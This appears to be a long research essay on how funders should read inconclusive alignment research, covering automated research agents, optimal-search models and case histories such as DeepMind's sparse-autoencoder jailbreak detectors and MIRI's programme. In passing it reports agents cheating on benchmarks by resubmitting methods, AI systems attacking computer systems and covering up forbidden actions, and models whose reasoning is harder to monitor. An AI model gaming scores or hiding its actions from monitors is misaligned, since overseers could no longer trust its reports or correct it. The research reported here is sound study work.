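OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. They also stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

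By October, agents working without help were completing 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23% in March, The Rundown AI reports. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better agents may not explain the whole improvement. Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed at about 75% of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

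Falling research costs have not reduced spending. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. This fits the prediction that a search should expand when its costs fall, although OpenAI's researchers were mostly not searching for an alignment breakthrough.

The evidence on alignment research comes mainly from two studies by people working with Anthropic. Wen and colleagues had AI agents work on training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it does as well as if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, sometimes with approaches the researchers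 had expected to fail. But when the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Chen and colleagues tested agents on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model, looked at the score and tried again. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault, and they also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had never seen. These methods beat the proposals of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

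In another test, an agent spent 60 hours correcting an early version of a much larger model and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's own production training. The company warns that the tests are only stand-ins for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. The researchers also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of the runs, for example by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

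Both studies gave the agents a score to improve. Chen and colleagues chose such faults partly for that reason, and contrast them with problems such as scalable oversight, where a fallible person has to judge whether a method works. A later version has this limit in its title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Wen and colleagues expect the main obstacle in alignment research to shift from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Agents are still poor at designing evaluations. When METR asked AI models for new ones, its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

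Human checking could also use up much of the saving. At Chen and colleagues' rates, 1.6 minutes of a researcher's time costs as much as an hour of an agent's. If an hour of an agent's work replaces an hour of a researcher's, a researcher would have to check it in about ten minutes to cut the total cost to a fifth, as in the example. Checking that quickly is easy when a benchmark supplies the score, but much harder when somebody has to decide whether a new theory describes real AI systems.

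Mathematical agendas may be an exception, because computers can check many proofs. In October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions, but it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. An agenda that was expensive mainly because of its proofs, rather than its definitions, may now be affordable.

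Cheap agents also tend to pursue the same ideas. Wen and colleagues compared nine agents that each started in a different research direction with nine that chose their own. The second group soon converged on a few ideas, made slower progress and ended with a lower score. In the study of ten faults, 98% of the methods that agents proposed against flattery used the same published technique. A funder who wanted cheap agents to explore the neglected agendas would have to assign them to those agendas.

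## What to conclude when an agenda reports neither success nor failure

Cheaper research helps a funder only if the results show which agendas work. In Benkert and Letina's model they always do, because examining the right project brings success and examining any other "leads to a dead end". Alignment teams more often finish a grant with some papers, some partial results and a request for more time. The funder then has to judge how strongly this inconclusive result counts against the agenda, and whether it makes the other agendas more promising.

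### How much one fruitless look shows

The answer depends on the detection probability α, the chance that examining the right agenda once reveals that it is right. Suppose an agenda has probability p of being the right one, and the funder examines it once without success. By Bayes' rule, its probability falls to

p(1 − α)/(1 − αp).

The probability of every other possibility, including that no agenda works, rises by a factor of 1/(1 − αp).

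Suppose a funder is considering three agendas, at most one of which can work. A has a 30% chance of working, B has 20% and C has 10%, which leaves a 40% chance that none works. The funder examines A and sees no success.

| | A | B | C | None works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the look | 30% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| After it, if α = 1 | 0% | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| After it, if α = 0.5 | 18% | 24% | 12% | 47% |
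| After it, if α = 0.1 | 28% | 21% | 10% | 41% |

When α is 1, the team would have shown success by now if A were right, so the lack of a result rules A out. But when α is 0.1, the team would probably not have shown success yet even if A is right, so the funder learns almost nothing about A or the other agendas. A funder who treated the lack of a result as failure in this second case would rule out an agenda that still had a 28% chance of being right, and would put B's chance at 29% instead of 21%.

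The detection probability, α, usually grows with the time and money a team has had. If success arrives at a constant rate λ when the agenda is right, then α after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). After a two-year grant, α is 63% if the rate is 0.5 a year, but less than 10% if the rate is 0.05.

### Where to look next, and when to stop

Ross (1968), in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, studied a search in which a look can miss. An object is in one of several boxes. A look in box i costs cᵢ and finds the object with probability αᵢ if it is there. The searcher can look in the same box again, and can give up at any time. Ross proved that if the reward is the same wherever the object is, the searcher should always do one of two things: look in a box with the highest current value of

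αᵢ·pᵢ/cᵢ,

or stop. This ratio is the chance that the next look succeeds, per pound spent.

Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, credits the ordering rule to the statistician David Blackwell. To see why it works, compare searching box i and then box j with searching them in the reverse order. Both orders have the same chance of finding the object, and they leave the searcher with the same beliefs if both searches fail. They differ only in what is saved if the first search succeeds. Starting with i saves the cost of j, cⱼ, with probability αᵢ·pᵢ, and starting with j saves the cost of i, cᵢ, with probability αⱼ·pⱼ. So i should come first if αᵢ·pᵢ·cⱼ is larger than αⱼ·pⱼ·cᵢ, which means that αᵢ·pᵢ/cᵢ is larger than αⱼ·pⱼ/cⱼ.

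A searcher who follows this rule often returns to places already searched. In one of Lidbetter's examples, an object is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and searching the right box has a 50% chance of finding it. After one failed search, the object is twice as likely to be in the other box, so the searcher looks there next. If that search also fails, the two boxes are equally likely again.

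*Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* (Chew, 1973) added a place that nobody can search, like the locked drawers in the desk puzzle, and a penalty for giving up without finding the object. Ross treats such a place as a box with an α of zero, and shows that a penalty for giving up affects the search in the same way as an equal reward for success. An alignment funder's search is therefore the same whether the funder aims to win a prize or to avoid a loss of the same size.

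Under this rule, how long the funder should search among agendas A, B and C depends on α. Suppose the prize is 100 and each look costs 8. If α is 1, the looks at A, B and C are worth 30, 29 and 20 in turn, so the funder should examine all three if necessary. If α is 0.5, the first look at A is worth 15. If it fails, a look at B is worth 12, and if that fails, a second look at A is worth 10. If that fails too, the best available look is worth only 7.4, so the funder should stop without examining C, even though there is still a 41% chance that one of the three would work. If α is 0.1, even the first look is worth only 3, so the funder should not start.

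This search ends only because the breakthrough may be in the unsearchable place. If the funder were certain that one of the three agendas worked, at least one of them would always have a chance of one in three or better of being the right one. With an α of 0.5, a look at that agenda would be worth at least 16.7, so the funder should continue until one succeeds. Ross shows more generally that the searcher should never give up if every box can be searched and the sum of cᵢ/αᵢ over all boxes is less than the prize.

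A funder who considers only the next look or two can still stop too early. Chew found that looking as many steps ahead as there are places to search is enough if the size of the penalty meets a certain condition, but Ross shows with a two-box example that it is not enough in general. The object has a 40% chance of being in the first box, where a look always finds it, and a 60% chance of being in the second, where a look finds it 65% of the time. Each look costs 50 and the prize is 100. The best plan with one or two looks loses 1 on average, but a plan with three looks gains about 2, and searching until the object turns up gains almost 4.

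Another of Ross's examples shows that looking for bad news can be worthwhile. An object has a 75% chance of being in a box where it is worth nothing, and a 25% chance of being in one where it is worth 210. Searching a box always finds the object if it is there, and costs 5 for the worthless box and 10 for the other. Going straight to the valuable box gains 42.5 on average. Checking the worthless box first gains 45, because three times out of four the searcher finds the object there and avoids the larger cost. For an alignment funder, a cheap study that might find an obstacle common to all the agendas would be like checking the worthless box, and would make the unsearchable place partly searchable.

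### Whether the endless search survives

Benkert and Letina do not consider looks that can miss, but it is easy to add them to their model. If the funder has examined a share l of the projects once each, without success, the next slice of untried projects is worth

αpv/(1 − αpl).

For any known α above zero, the value of the next slice still rises with each failure. So the argument that no round can be the last still holds, provided the funder can examine slices as thin as they like. But the rise gets smaller as α falls. With a prior of 0.5, examining nearly all the other projects without success doubles the value of the next slice if α is 1, raises it by a third if α is 0.5, and raises it by only 5% if α is 0.1.

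The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the prize is 100 and costs start at 10 and rise without limit. The funder can examine a project more than once, and each examination has a new chance of success.

| Detection probability | Most projects the funder would examine | Examined a second time | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | none | 44% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 19% | 35% |
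| 0.5 | 69% | 38% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 22% | none | 3% |
| 0.2 or less | none | none | 0% |

If a look at a project misses half the time when there is a breakthrough to find, the funder spends part of the money on second looks at cheap projects and never reaches some expensive ones. If it misses four times out of five, the search isn't worth starting.

If every look costs at least some minimum amount, the search ends for any value of α, because the chance that another look will succeed eventually becomes too small to justify the minimum cost. A search through agendas that cannot be divided ends for the same reason.

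### When nobody knows the detection probability

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Its two flight recorders carried beacons that should have sent sound signals under water. Two ships listened for 31 days along the plane's intended path and heard nothing. Two later sonar searches also failed. French investigators then asked Stone, Keller and colleagues to calculate where the wreck was likely to be, taking all these failures into account (*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, 2014).

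Stone and colleagues estimated that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and that the ships had a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon if they passed close enough. They capped the second figure at 90% because manufacturers and operators had tended to give optimistic estimates in past searches. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92% chance of hearing at least one. If a crash that destroyed one would destroy both, the chance was 72%. The researchers thought the second case more likely and settled on 77%.

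They still had doubts about the beacons, so they also drew a second map on the assumption that both had failed. In April 2011, after a week of searching, a team found the wreck in an area that the ships had already covered thoroughly but that was marked as likely on the second map. Investigators later connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, and it gave no signal. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, a comment published in 2014, adds that searchers who had ruled out the covered area completely would never have found the wreck.

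Stone and colleagues concluded that they should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and of each location together. The same step matters for agendas, because a funder may not know whether a second look has an independent chance of success. Suppose that α is 0.5 for agendas A, B and C. This could mean that each look independently succeeds half the time when the agenda is right. It could also mean that there is a 50% chance that the team's testing method always detects a correct agenda and a 50% chance that it never does.

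After one fruitless look at A, a second look with the same method may be a fresh attempt, or the method itself may be what failed. The three agendas' chances are the same in both cases, and so is the 12% chance that a first look at B succeeds. But a second look at A has a 9% chance of success in the first case and none in the second, because if A is right, the method has already failed to show it. In the second case, the funder should pay for a different test of A, just as the investigators stopped listening and used sonar, rather than for a longer run of the old test.

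### A bad approach or a hard problem

In Wu's model, an agenda may also report neither success nor failure because the whole problem is hard. A solver pays a fixed cost to come up with a new approach. Each approach is independently valid with the same probability, so several may be valid or none. The solver divides a fixed amount of effort among the approaches found so far. A flawed approach never succeeds, while a valid one succeeds at a constant rate, which is high if the problem is easy and low if it is hard. The solver doesn't know whether the problem is easy or hard.

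If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to work on one approach for a set time, move on to a new one if it hasn't succeeded, and never go back. The set time is longer when new approaches cost more, and shorter when valid approaches succeed quickly.

A solver who doesn't know how hard a problem is should alternate between new approaches and old ones. In one of Wu's examples, a valid approach takes on average 1 unit of time to solve a hard problem and half a unit to solve an easy one. Each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. The solver works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on a second until 2.12, then divides effort between the two until 2.25 before starting a third.

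Wu's formulas show why the solver returns to the first approach. When the solver leaves it, the approach has a 41% chance of being valid, and the chance that the problem is hard has risen to 60%. After an equal trial of the second approach without success, the chance that the problem is hard is 69%. The first approach's lack of success is now weaker evidence that it is flawed, so its chance of being valid has risen to 43%, although nobody has worked on it in the meantime. Its expected rate of success has hardly changed, because even a valid approach succeeds slowly on a hard problem. But the expected rate for a new approach has fallen by about 7%, so returning to the old approaches for a while is better than paying for another.

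A team's lack of success is stronger evidence that the whole field is hard when the same effort was spread over two approaches instead of one. If the solver had spent all 2.12 units of time on the first approach, the chance that the problem is hard would be 57% instead of 69%. It would already have peaked at about 60% and started to fall back towards 50%. The longer one approach goes without success, the surer the solver becomes that it is flawed, and work on a flawed approach is no evidence about the difficulty of the problem. This is why Wu's solver never gives up on new approaches when hard problems are merely slow to solve, because enough work on the old ones eventually restores its confidence in the problem.

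Wu then considers an investor who pays an entrepreneur to solve the problem but cannot see which approaches the entrepreneur is working on. The investor can offer only a share of the prize, while the entrepreneur bears the whole cost of developing new approaches. The entrepreneur therefore takes up new approaches more slowly than would be best for the two of them together, and stays too long on each. This happens even though the entrepreneur wants to succeed as soon as possible, whereas earlier objections to trusting grant-holders assumed that they want the money to continue.

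The investor can reduce this problem by changing the entrepreneur's share over time. If both sides know how hard the project is, the share should start high and shrink, because an approach that the entrepreneur starts early adds to the chance of success from then on. If they don't know, the share may need to rise for a while to keep a discouraged entrepreneur exploring.

An alignment researcher may be in a similar position. Moving to a new approach can mean learning another field and publishing nothing for a year, while most of the benefit of a breakthrough would go to other people. But a funder can often see more than Wu's investor can, and could pay for that year directly. The funder should find out how many different approaches a team has tried before concluding anything from its silence.

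### Dead ends that nobody reports

Sometimes a team is silent because it has already found that its agenda doesn't work. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model two firms that start on the same risky line of research, which may be a dead end, and can switch to a safer, less valuable line. A firm that succeeds on the risky line takes out a patent, so its rival finds out. A firm that reaches a dead end switches to the safe line without telling anyone, because a rival still working on the risky line can't compete with it there.

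Each firm can still learn something from the other's silence. If the risky line has a probability μ of being good at the start, and the rival makes discoveries at a rate λ, then after a time t without news the probability is

μ/(1 + (1 − μ)λt).

The longer a rival stays silent, the more likely it is to have found a dead end without reporting it. In an example based on drug development, a line of research starts with a 17% chance of being good. After 36 months without news from its faster rival, the slower firm lowers its estimate to about 6% and gives up, even if the rival has found neither success nor a dead end.

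Secrecy therefore wastes money, both when firms repeat work that has already failed elsewhere and when they abandon lines that might have succeeded. In the example, firms spend an average of 14.9 years and $499 million on risky research for each successful drug. If they shared their dead ends, they would spend 11 years and $382 million. Akcigit and Liu put the total loss at 12% to 13% of what the research could be worth, nearly all of it from repeated work. These figures come from a simple calibration and are only rough.

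The loss is 12% even if the safe line offers a profit of only one dollar, because a dollar is enough to make secrecy worthwhile. By the same reasoning, a small payment is enough to end the secrecy. Akcigit and Liu design a scheme in which a firm pays its rival for proving a dead end. In the one-dollar case, payments of 50 and 20 cents would recover $19.3 million. Akcigit and Liu don't present the scheme as practical, since the right payments depend on details that nobody outside the model would know. But a funder could use the basic idea by paying for good evidence of failure.

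Many alignment researchers would be glad to see another team succeed, and most are not racing for a patent. *Position* (2024), a paper on negative results in machine learning, cites economics research which found that publishing failures can benefit both competing researchers and society when competition is not winner-take-all. Even so, according to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI researchers seldom publish negative results, because journals and conferences often reject them, writing them up takes time, and they attract few citations.

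The cost of unreported failures is uncertain. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate by Chalmers and Glasziou that 85% of research investment is avoidably wasted, but that figure covers avoidable waste of every kind. Mandatory reporting can also discourage new research. Wang (2024) found that when drug companies had to disclose failed clinical trials, others learned from them, but the companies with the most knowledge to lose became less willing to start new trials.

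Whether teams report their failures also affects what a funder should conclude when a team reports nothing. Suppose an agenda has a 30% chance of being right. Within three years, its team has a 50% chance of succeeding if the agenda is right, and a 50% chance of proving it a dead end if it is wrong.

| Dead ends that teams report | Chance that a silent agenda is right | Chance that its team already knows it is a dead end |
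|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 0% |
| One in five | 19% | 36% |
| None | 18% | 41% |

If teams report every dead end, silence means only that the work is unfinished and isn't evidence for or against the agenda. If they report only one in five dead ends, their own teams know that more than a third of the agendas with no reported result are hopeless. Another funder who doesn't know this may pay someone to rediscover the same dead end.

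### What to agree before the work begins

Silence counts as evidence only if a team has said in advance what it would expect to show by a certain date if its agenda were right, and how likely it would be to show it (the detection probability). For silence to lower the probability that an agenda is right from 30% to 10%, the detection probability must be at least 74%. Few alignment teams could promise a finished solution within one grant with that much confidence, so most would have to name an intermediate result.

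A team on the wrong agenda might still produce a promising intermediate result, so funders need to estimate how likely the result is if the agenda is right and how likely it is if the agenda is wrong. For example, a team studying how neural networks learn might set out to predict when an unfamiliar network's behaviour will change during training. Suppose funders give the agenda a 30% chance of being right, and think the team has a 90% chance of succeeding if it is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong. Success would then raise the agenda's chance to 44%, and failure would lower it to 8%. If a team on the wrong agenda would succeed 85% of the time, success would raise the chance only to 31% and failure would lower it only to 22%, so the test would hardly be worth running.

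The team should also say what else could explain a missed result. A shortage of computing power or a late start would affect only this attempt, while a faulty test would affect any repeat with the same test. An obstacle common to several agendas would make the funder less hopeful about all of them. The team should describe what would convince it that the agenda was a dead end, and agree to publish that finding. The funder can help by setting aside money for the write-up and letting the team keep part of the grant for its next idea.

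Teams will probably overestimate their chances, as the makers of search equipment did. A funder with many agendas can check for this. In the example, a team has a 62% chance of producing its intermediate result, after allowing for the chance that its agenda is wrong. If 20 teams gave similar figures, about 12 should succeed. If only five do, the funder should suspect that the teams overestimated their agendas, their ability to show results, or both. It should then be slower to treat any one team's lack of a result as proof of failure.

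For some theoretical agendas, an honest team might say it has only a 10% chance of showing anything decisive within two years. A funder can still reasonably back such an agenda, but should expect no decisive result in that time and so cannot cite the lack of one as the reason for stopping.

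## How alignment agendas and their funding have ended in practice

Alignment agendas often end, but seldom because anyone has shown that they cannot work. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) reports that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since one of its authors entered the field. If those agendas had failed as clearly as projects do in Benkert and Letina's model, researchers should by now be able to point to many published refutations, but they can point to very few.

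### The Graveyard

The fullest list of agendas is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers roughly 70 agendas over the year to November 2025. Arb Research, a consultancy, produced it with funding from Coefficient Giving and spent about two hours on each entry.

The reviewers judged whether an agenda was active mainly by its public output. According to *Methodology*, they moved agendas with no output that year to the bottom of the list and put inactive ones in a section called the "Graveyard". In most cases, they first asked people involved in the agenda whether the review had missed any work.

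An agenda can therefore enter the Graveyard without anyone explaining why it stopped. One entry reads "Half of FAIR including JEPA". FAIR is Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, and JEPA is a design for systems that learn by predicting their surroundings. JEPA's best-known advocate, Yann LeCun, announced in November 2025 that he was moving from Meta to a new company that would pursue similar ideas. Another entry is "Science of Evals", the study of how to test AI models properly, where the reviewers added "but see" to point to other work. Neither entry includes a negative result. JEPA's researchers lost their place at Meta, and work on the science of evals seems to have slowed, at least under that name.

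The reviewers separately listed groups that were still active but had published no technical safety work that year, including Conjecture, a company working on what it calls cognitive software. A funder who looked only at publications could easily assume such a group was inactive.

The Graveyard gives little evidence of how often agendas fail, because the reviewers recorded activity, not results. The review would list an agenda as active if people were still publishing on it, even if it had failed a decisive test. The reviewers also define an agenda loosely, as work that shares methods, aims or leaders, and such work can continue despite almost any single finding. They found that technical critiques were "somewhat rare".

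### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

The best-documented negative result in recent alignment research concerns an agenda that the review does list as alive. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Each number plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so researchers cannot read off the concepts one number at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to separate them. It learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of "features":

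x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Each d is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, each f is the strength of that feature in this activation, and b is a constant. The autoencoder has far more features available than there are numbers in x, but its training discourages it from using many at once. In the simplest version, training minimises

squared error of the reconstruction + w × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ),

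where no f can be negative and w sets the size of the penalty. Researchers hoped that each feature would match one concept that people understand. They could then look for the features that stand for deception, for example, and catch a model that was deceiving its users.

In 2024, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind mainly aimed to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study how they work. A year later, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team published the results of a practical test in which they tried to detect harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training). To make the test hard, they used kinds of jailbreak that were not in the detectors' training data. They expected a detector built from a few autoencoder features to cope well because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns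 in the training examples.

The competing method was a linear probe, which multiplies every number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used one feature could not fit even the training examples. Detectors with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Retraining the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment".

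The team based that decision on more than one experiment. It had also failed to make autoencoders useful for removing knowledge from a model, and many features that seemed to have a clear meaning failed to activate on some examples that fit that meaning.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at first looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that they had "really wanted SAEs to win", but the advantage disappeared each time they searched hard for a strong competing method. In an early version of the paper, Kantamneni and Engels remarked that there were "surprisingly few negative results" about the practical value of autoencoders. A funder who had judged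 the agenda by its publications until then would have been too optimistic.

These two negative results are not independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) provided more independent evidence in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew what an autoencoder should find. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. This is a more basic problem than losing to a linear probe, because it suggests that an autoencoder can do what its training rewards and still miss most of the features researchers want it to find. How far the finding applies to real language models depends on how closely the artificial data resemble those models' activations.

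The DeepMind researchers stayed together and changed their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and seven co-authors, describes the team's move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". The team now picks problems that matter directly for safety and measures progress by experiment. Joshua Engels, who had helped lead the study with Kantamneni, was one of the co-authors. *Pragmatic interpretability*, from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers do this kind of work.

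Other researchers kept working on sparse coding, the agenda that includes autoencoders. Arb Research counted 44 outputs on it in the year of DeepMind's announcement, and very few agendas in the review had more. The tests had shown that current autoencoders did not make better detectors than simple probes in the conditions tried, but Kantamneni and colleagues said they could not rule out other uses. Many researchers still defend one of these, exploring a model without knowing in advance what to look for.

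The result made linear probes look better because the researchers had tested them side by side with autoencoders. The failure of one method alone would have been little evidence about the other, since both could have worked.

### Anthropic and the complete explanation

Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand fully how neural networks work by taking them apart and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved most of its effort to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

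Part of the explanation is that the original task, giving a complete account of a model's mechanisms, has proved difficult, whereas translating a model's internal activity into text is going well. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Most of Lindsey's reasons, however, concern new demands on the team. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needs people who can find out what a model was "thinking"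 at the time.

A team could make such a change because it expects to have less time, even if it is no more pessimistic about the old agenda. Suppose the team gives full explanation a 20% chance of success within ten years but only a 1% chance within two. If it comes to expect superintelligence in two years, it should probably drop the agenda, even though neither estimate has changed. An outsider who took the decision as evidence against full explanation would be counting the deadline twice.

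The team is still developing methods. Two months before the announcement, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented, in *Circuits Updates*, a better version of a tool for reading out the concepts that a model represents midway through its calculations. The new version showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, largely because they discarded noisy parts of the data. Such a tool would help with near-term investigations, and also with a full explanation of a model if anyone returns to that goal.

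Some people think both companies should have changed course sooner. In a discussion of *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, judged that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety overall because its researchers could have done something more useful. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse. These are criticisms of how researchers spent their time and pursued the agenda, and both could be right even if the agenda would eventually have worked.

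### MIRI's technical programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, came closer than either company to declaring its research a failure. In 2017 it began new research directions that aimed, roughly, to find foundations for AI systems whose workings people could understand from the start. It kept most of this work private, partly because it worried that the results might speed up the development of dangerous AI.

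MIRI reported slow progress in its December 2020 strategy update. Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the effort had largely failed, in the sense that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. They did not claim to have proved the approach impossible.

MIRI then looked for a better technical plan. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time without an international effort to halt the most advanced AI development. Later that year its agent foundations team left, and members continued their work elsewhere.

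MIRI's technical programme shrank in stages over about four years. This resembles the tapering in Benkert and Letina's model, except that each smaller round in the model examines new and more expensive projects. MIRI moved its money out of the search and into persuading governments to allow more time for a search.

MIRI was unusually frank about its disappointment, but most of the work is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell which ideas failed, whether they failed for a common reason, or whether a team with more money or better AI tools should try them again. Work on agent foundations, the older and more public part of the programme, has continued at other organisations. Gillen's team at Resolution now works on several of the same questions.

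### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and the company promised it a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's central plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then let many copies of it do most of the remaining work.

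The team lasted ten months. It published an early study of weak-to-strong training, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one, and the stronger model often did better than its supervisor. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that the company had been putting products ahead of safety.

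No research finding ended the team. Leike joined Anthropic, and Arb Research lists him among the people working on safety there. At the end of 2025, the reviewers found no named successor to the team at OpenAI and no public alignment agenda, although the company still had several safety teams and was about to add one on misalignment.

The research continued after the team ended. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* still lists weak-to-strong training as a live agenda, with the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time researchers and four outputs that year. Wen and colleagues gave the same problem to their AI agents in 2026. A funder who had treated the team's end as the failure of its agenda would have given up on this work shortly before it became much cheaper to pursue.

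### What kinds of ending these were

An agenda can end because evidence refutes its central claim or because its researchers lose the organisation that supports it. Researchers can also narrow it to a smaller goal, wind it down gradually, or stop publishing without giving a reason.

| Agenda | How it ended | Why | Dead end in the models' sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind | Narrowed, with one use refuted | Simpler detectors did better | Only for that use |
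| Complete explanation of neural networks at Anthropic | Narrowed | Difficulty and more urgent work | No |
| MIRI's technical programme | Tapered | Slow progress and too little time | Possibly in part, but the evidence is private |
| Superalignment at OpenAI | Dissolved for other reasons | Its leaders left after disputes over priorities | No |
| Science of evals, from the Graveyard | Silent | Unknown | Unknown |

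None of these agendas has clearly been shown to be wrong as a whole. The closest case is a narrow claim about using autoencoders as detectors, which researchers could test because they had a clear task, a score and a rival method to compare. Nobody has a similar test for whether a research programme will lead to an understanding of minds.

Five cases are too few to establish how rare dead ends are. If 20% of all endings were dead ends, a random sample of five would contain none about a third of the time. If 45% were, that would still happen about one time in twenty. These five cases aren't a random sample either. They are easy to study because large or outspoken organisations pursued these agendas and wrote about what they did. Two people who try an idea for six months on a small grant and then take other jobs may leave no public trace. If some of them found a good reason why the idea could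 never work, dead ends are more common than they appear.

In May 2026 Dan Braun planned a long list of ambitious safety research projects that had not worked out, to honour the people who had taken risks on them. Braun soon became uncomfortable about choosing projects without a more thorough analysis than seemed worthwhile, and abandoned the plan. The difficulty is partly social, because putting someone's research on such a list means publicly calling it a failure. Braun also thinks that job and funding incentives discourage ambitious research. The same incentives discourage people who depend on their next grant from announcing that the work funded by their last one failed.

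These histories matter more for the theorem about endless search than the exact frequency does. Under the theorem, a funder should move on to more expensive agendas because cheaper ones have been ruled out. At Google DeepMind, Anthropic, MIRI and OpenAI, people moved on without ruling out the agenda as a whole. A funder who treated these agendas as ruled out would overestimate the chances of the remaining ones.

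### Who pays in late 2026

Funding for the field grew quickly while some agendas were shrinking. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

| Recipient | Sum | Source and terms |
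|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Coefficient Giving, $52 million of it conditional |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million | Recommended by Coefficient Giving's staff, over two years |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Recommended renewal by Coefficient Giving's staff, over three years |
| FAR.AI | More than $30 million | Several funders, committed in 2025 |
| An institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety | $10 million | Coefficient Giving, an initial grant |
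| The Alignment Project | $7.5 million | OpenAI's contribution |

Not all of this funding pays for alignment research in the narrow sense. Epoch AI, for example, mostly measures and forecasts AI progress. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has a wider set of supporters than most, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). AI companies also pay for a lot of work directly. Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff, mostly at the companies, were working on what it calls iterative alignment, adjusting a model's behaviour by training on its outputs.

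In Benkert and Letina's model, a funder spends less as agendas fail. Coefficient Giving is spending more, for reasons that have little to do with earlier failures. It expects that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and a funder facing such a deadline should spend early. It also wants organisations to be ready for a possible wave of new donors, and argues that money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years because they need time to hire and plan.

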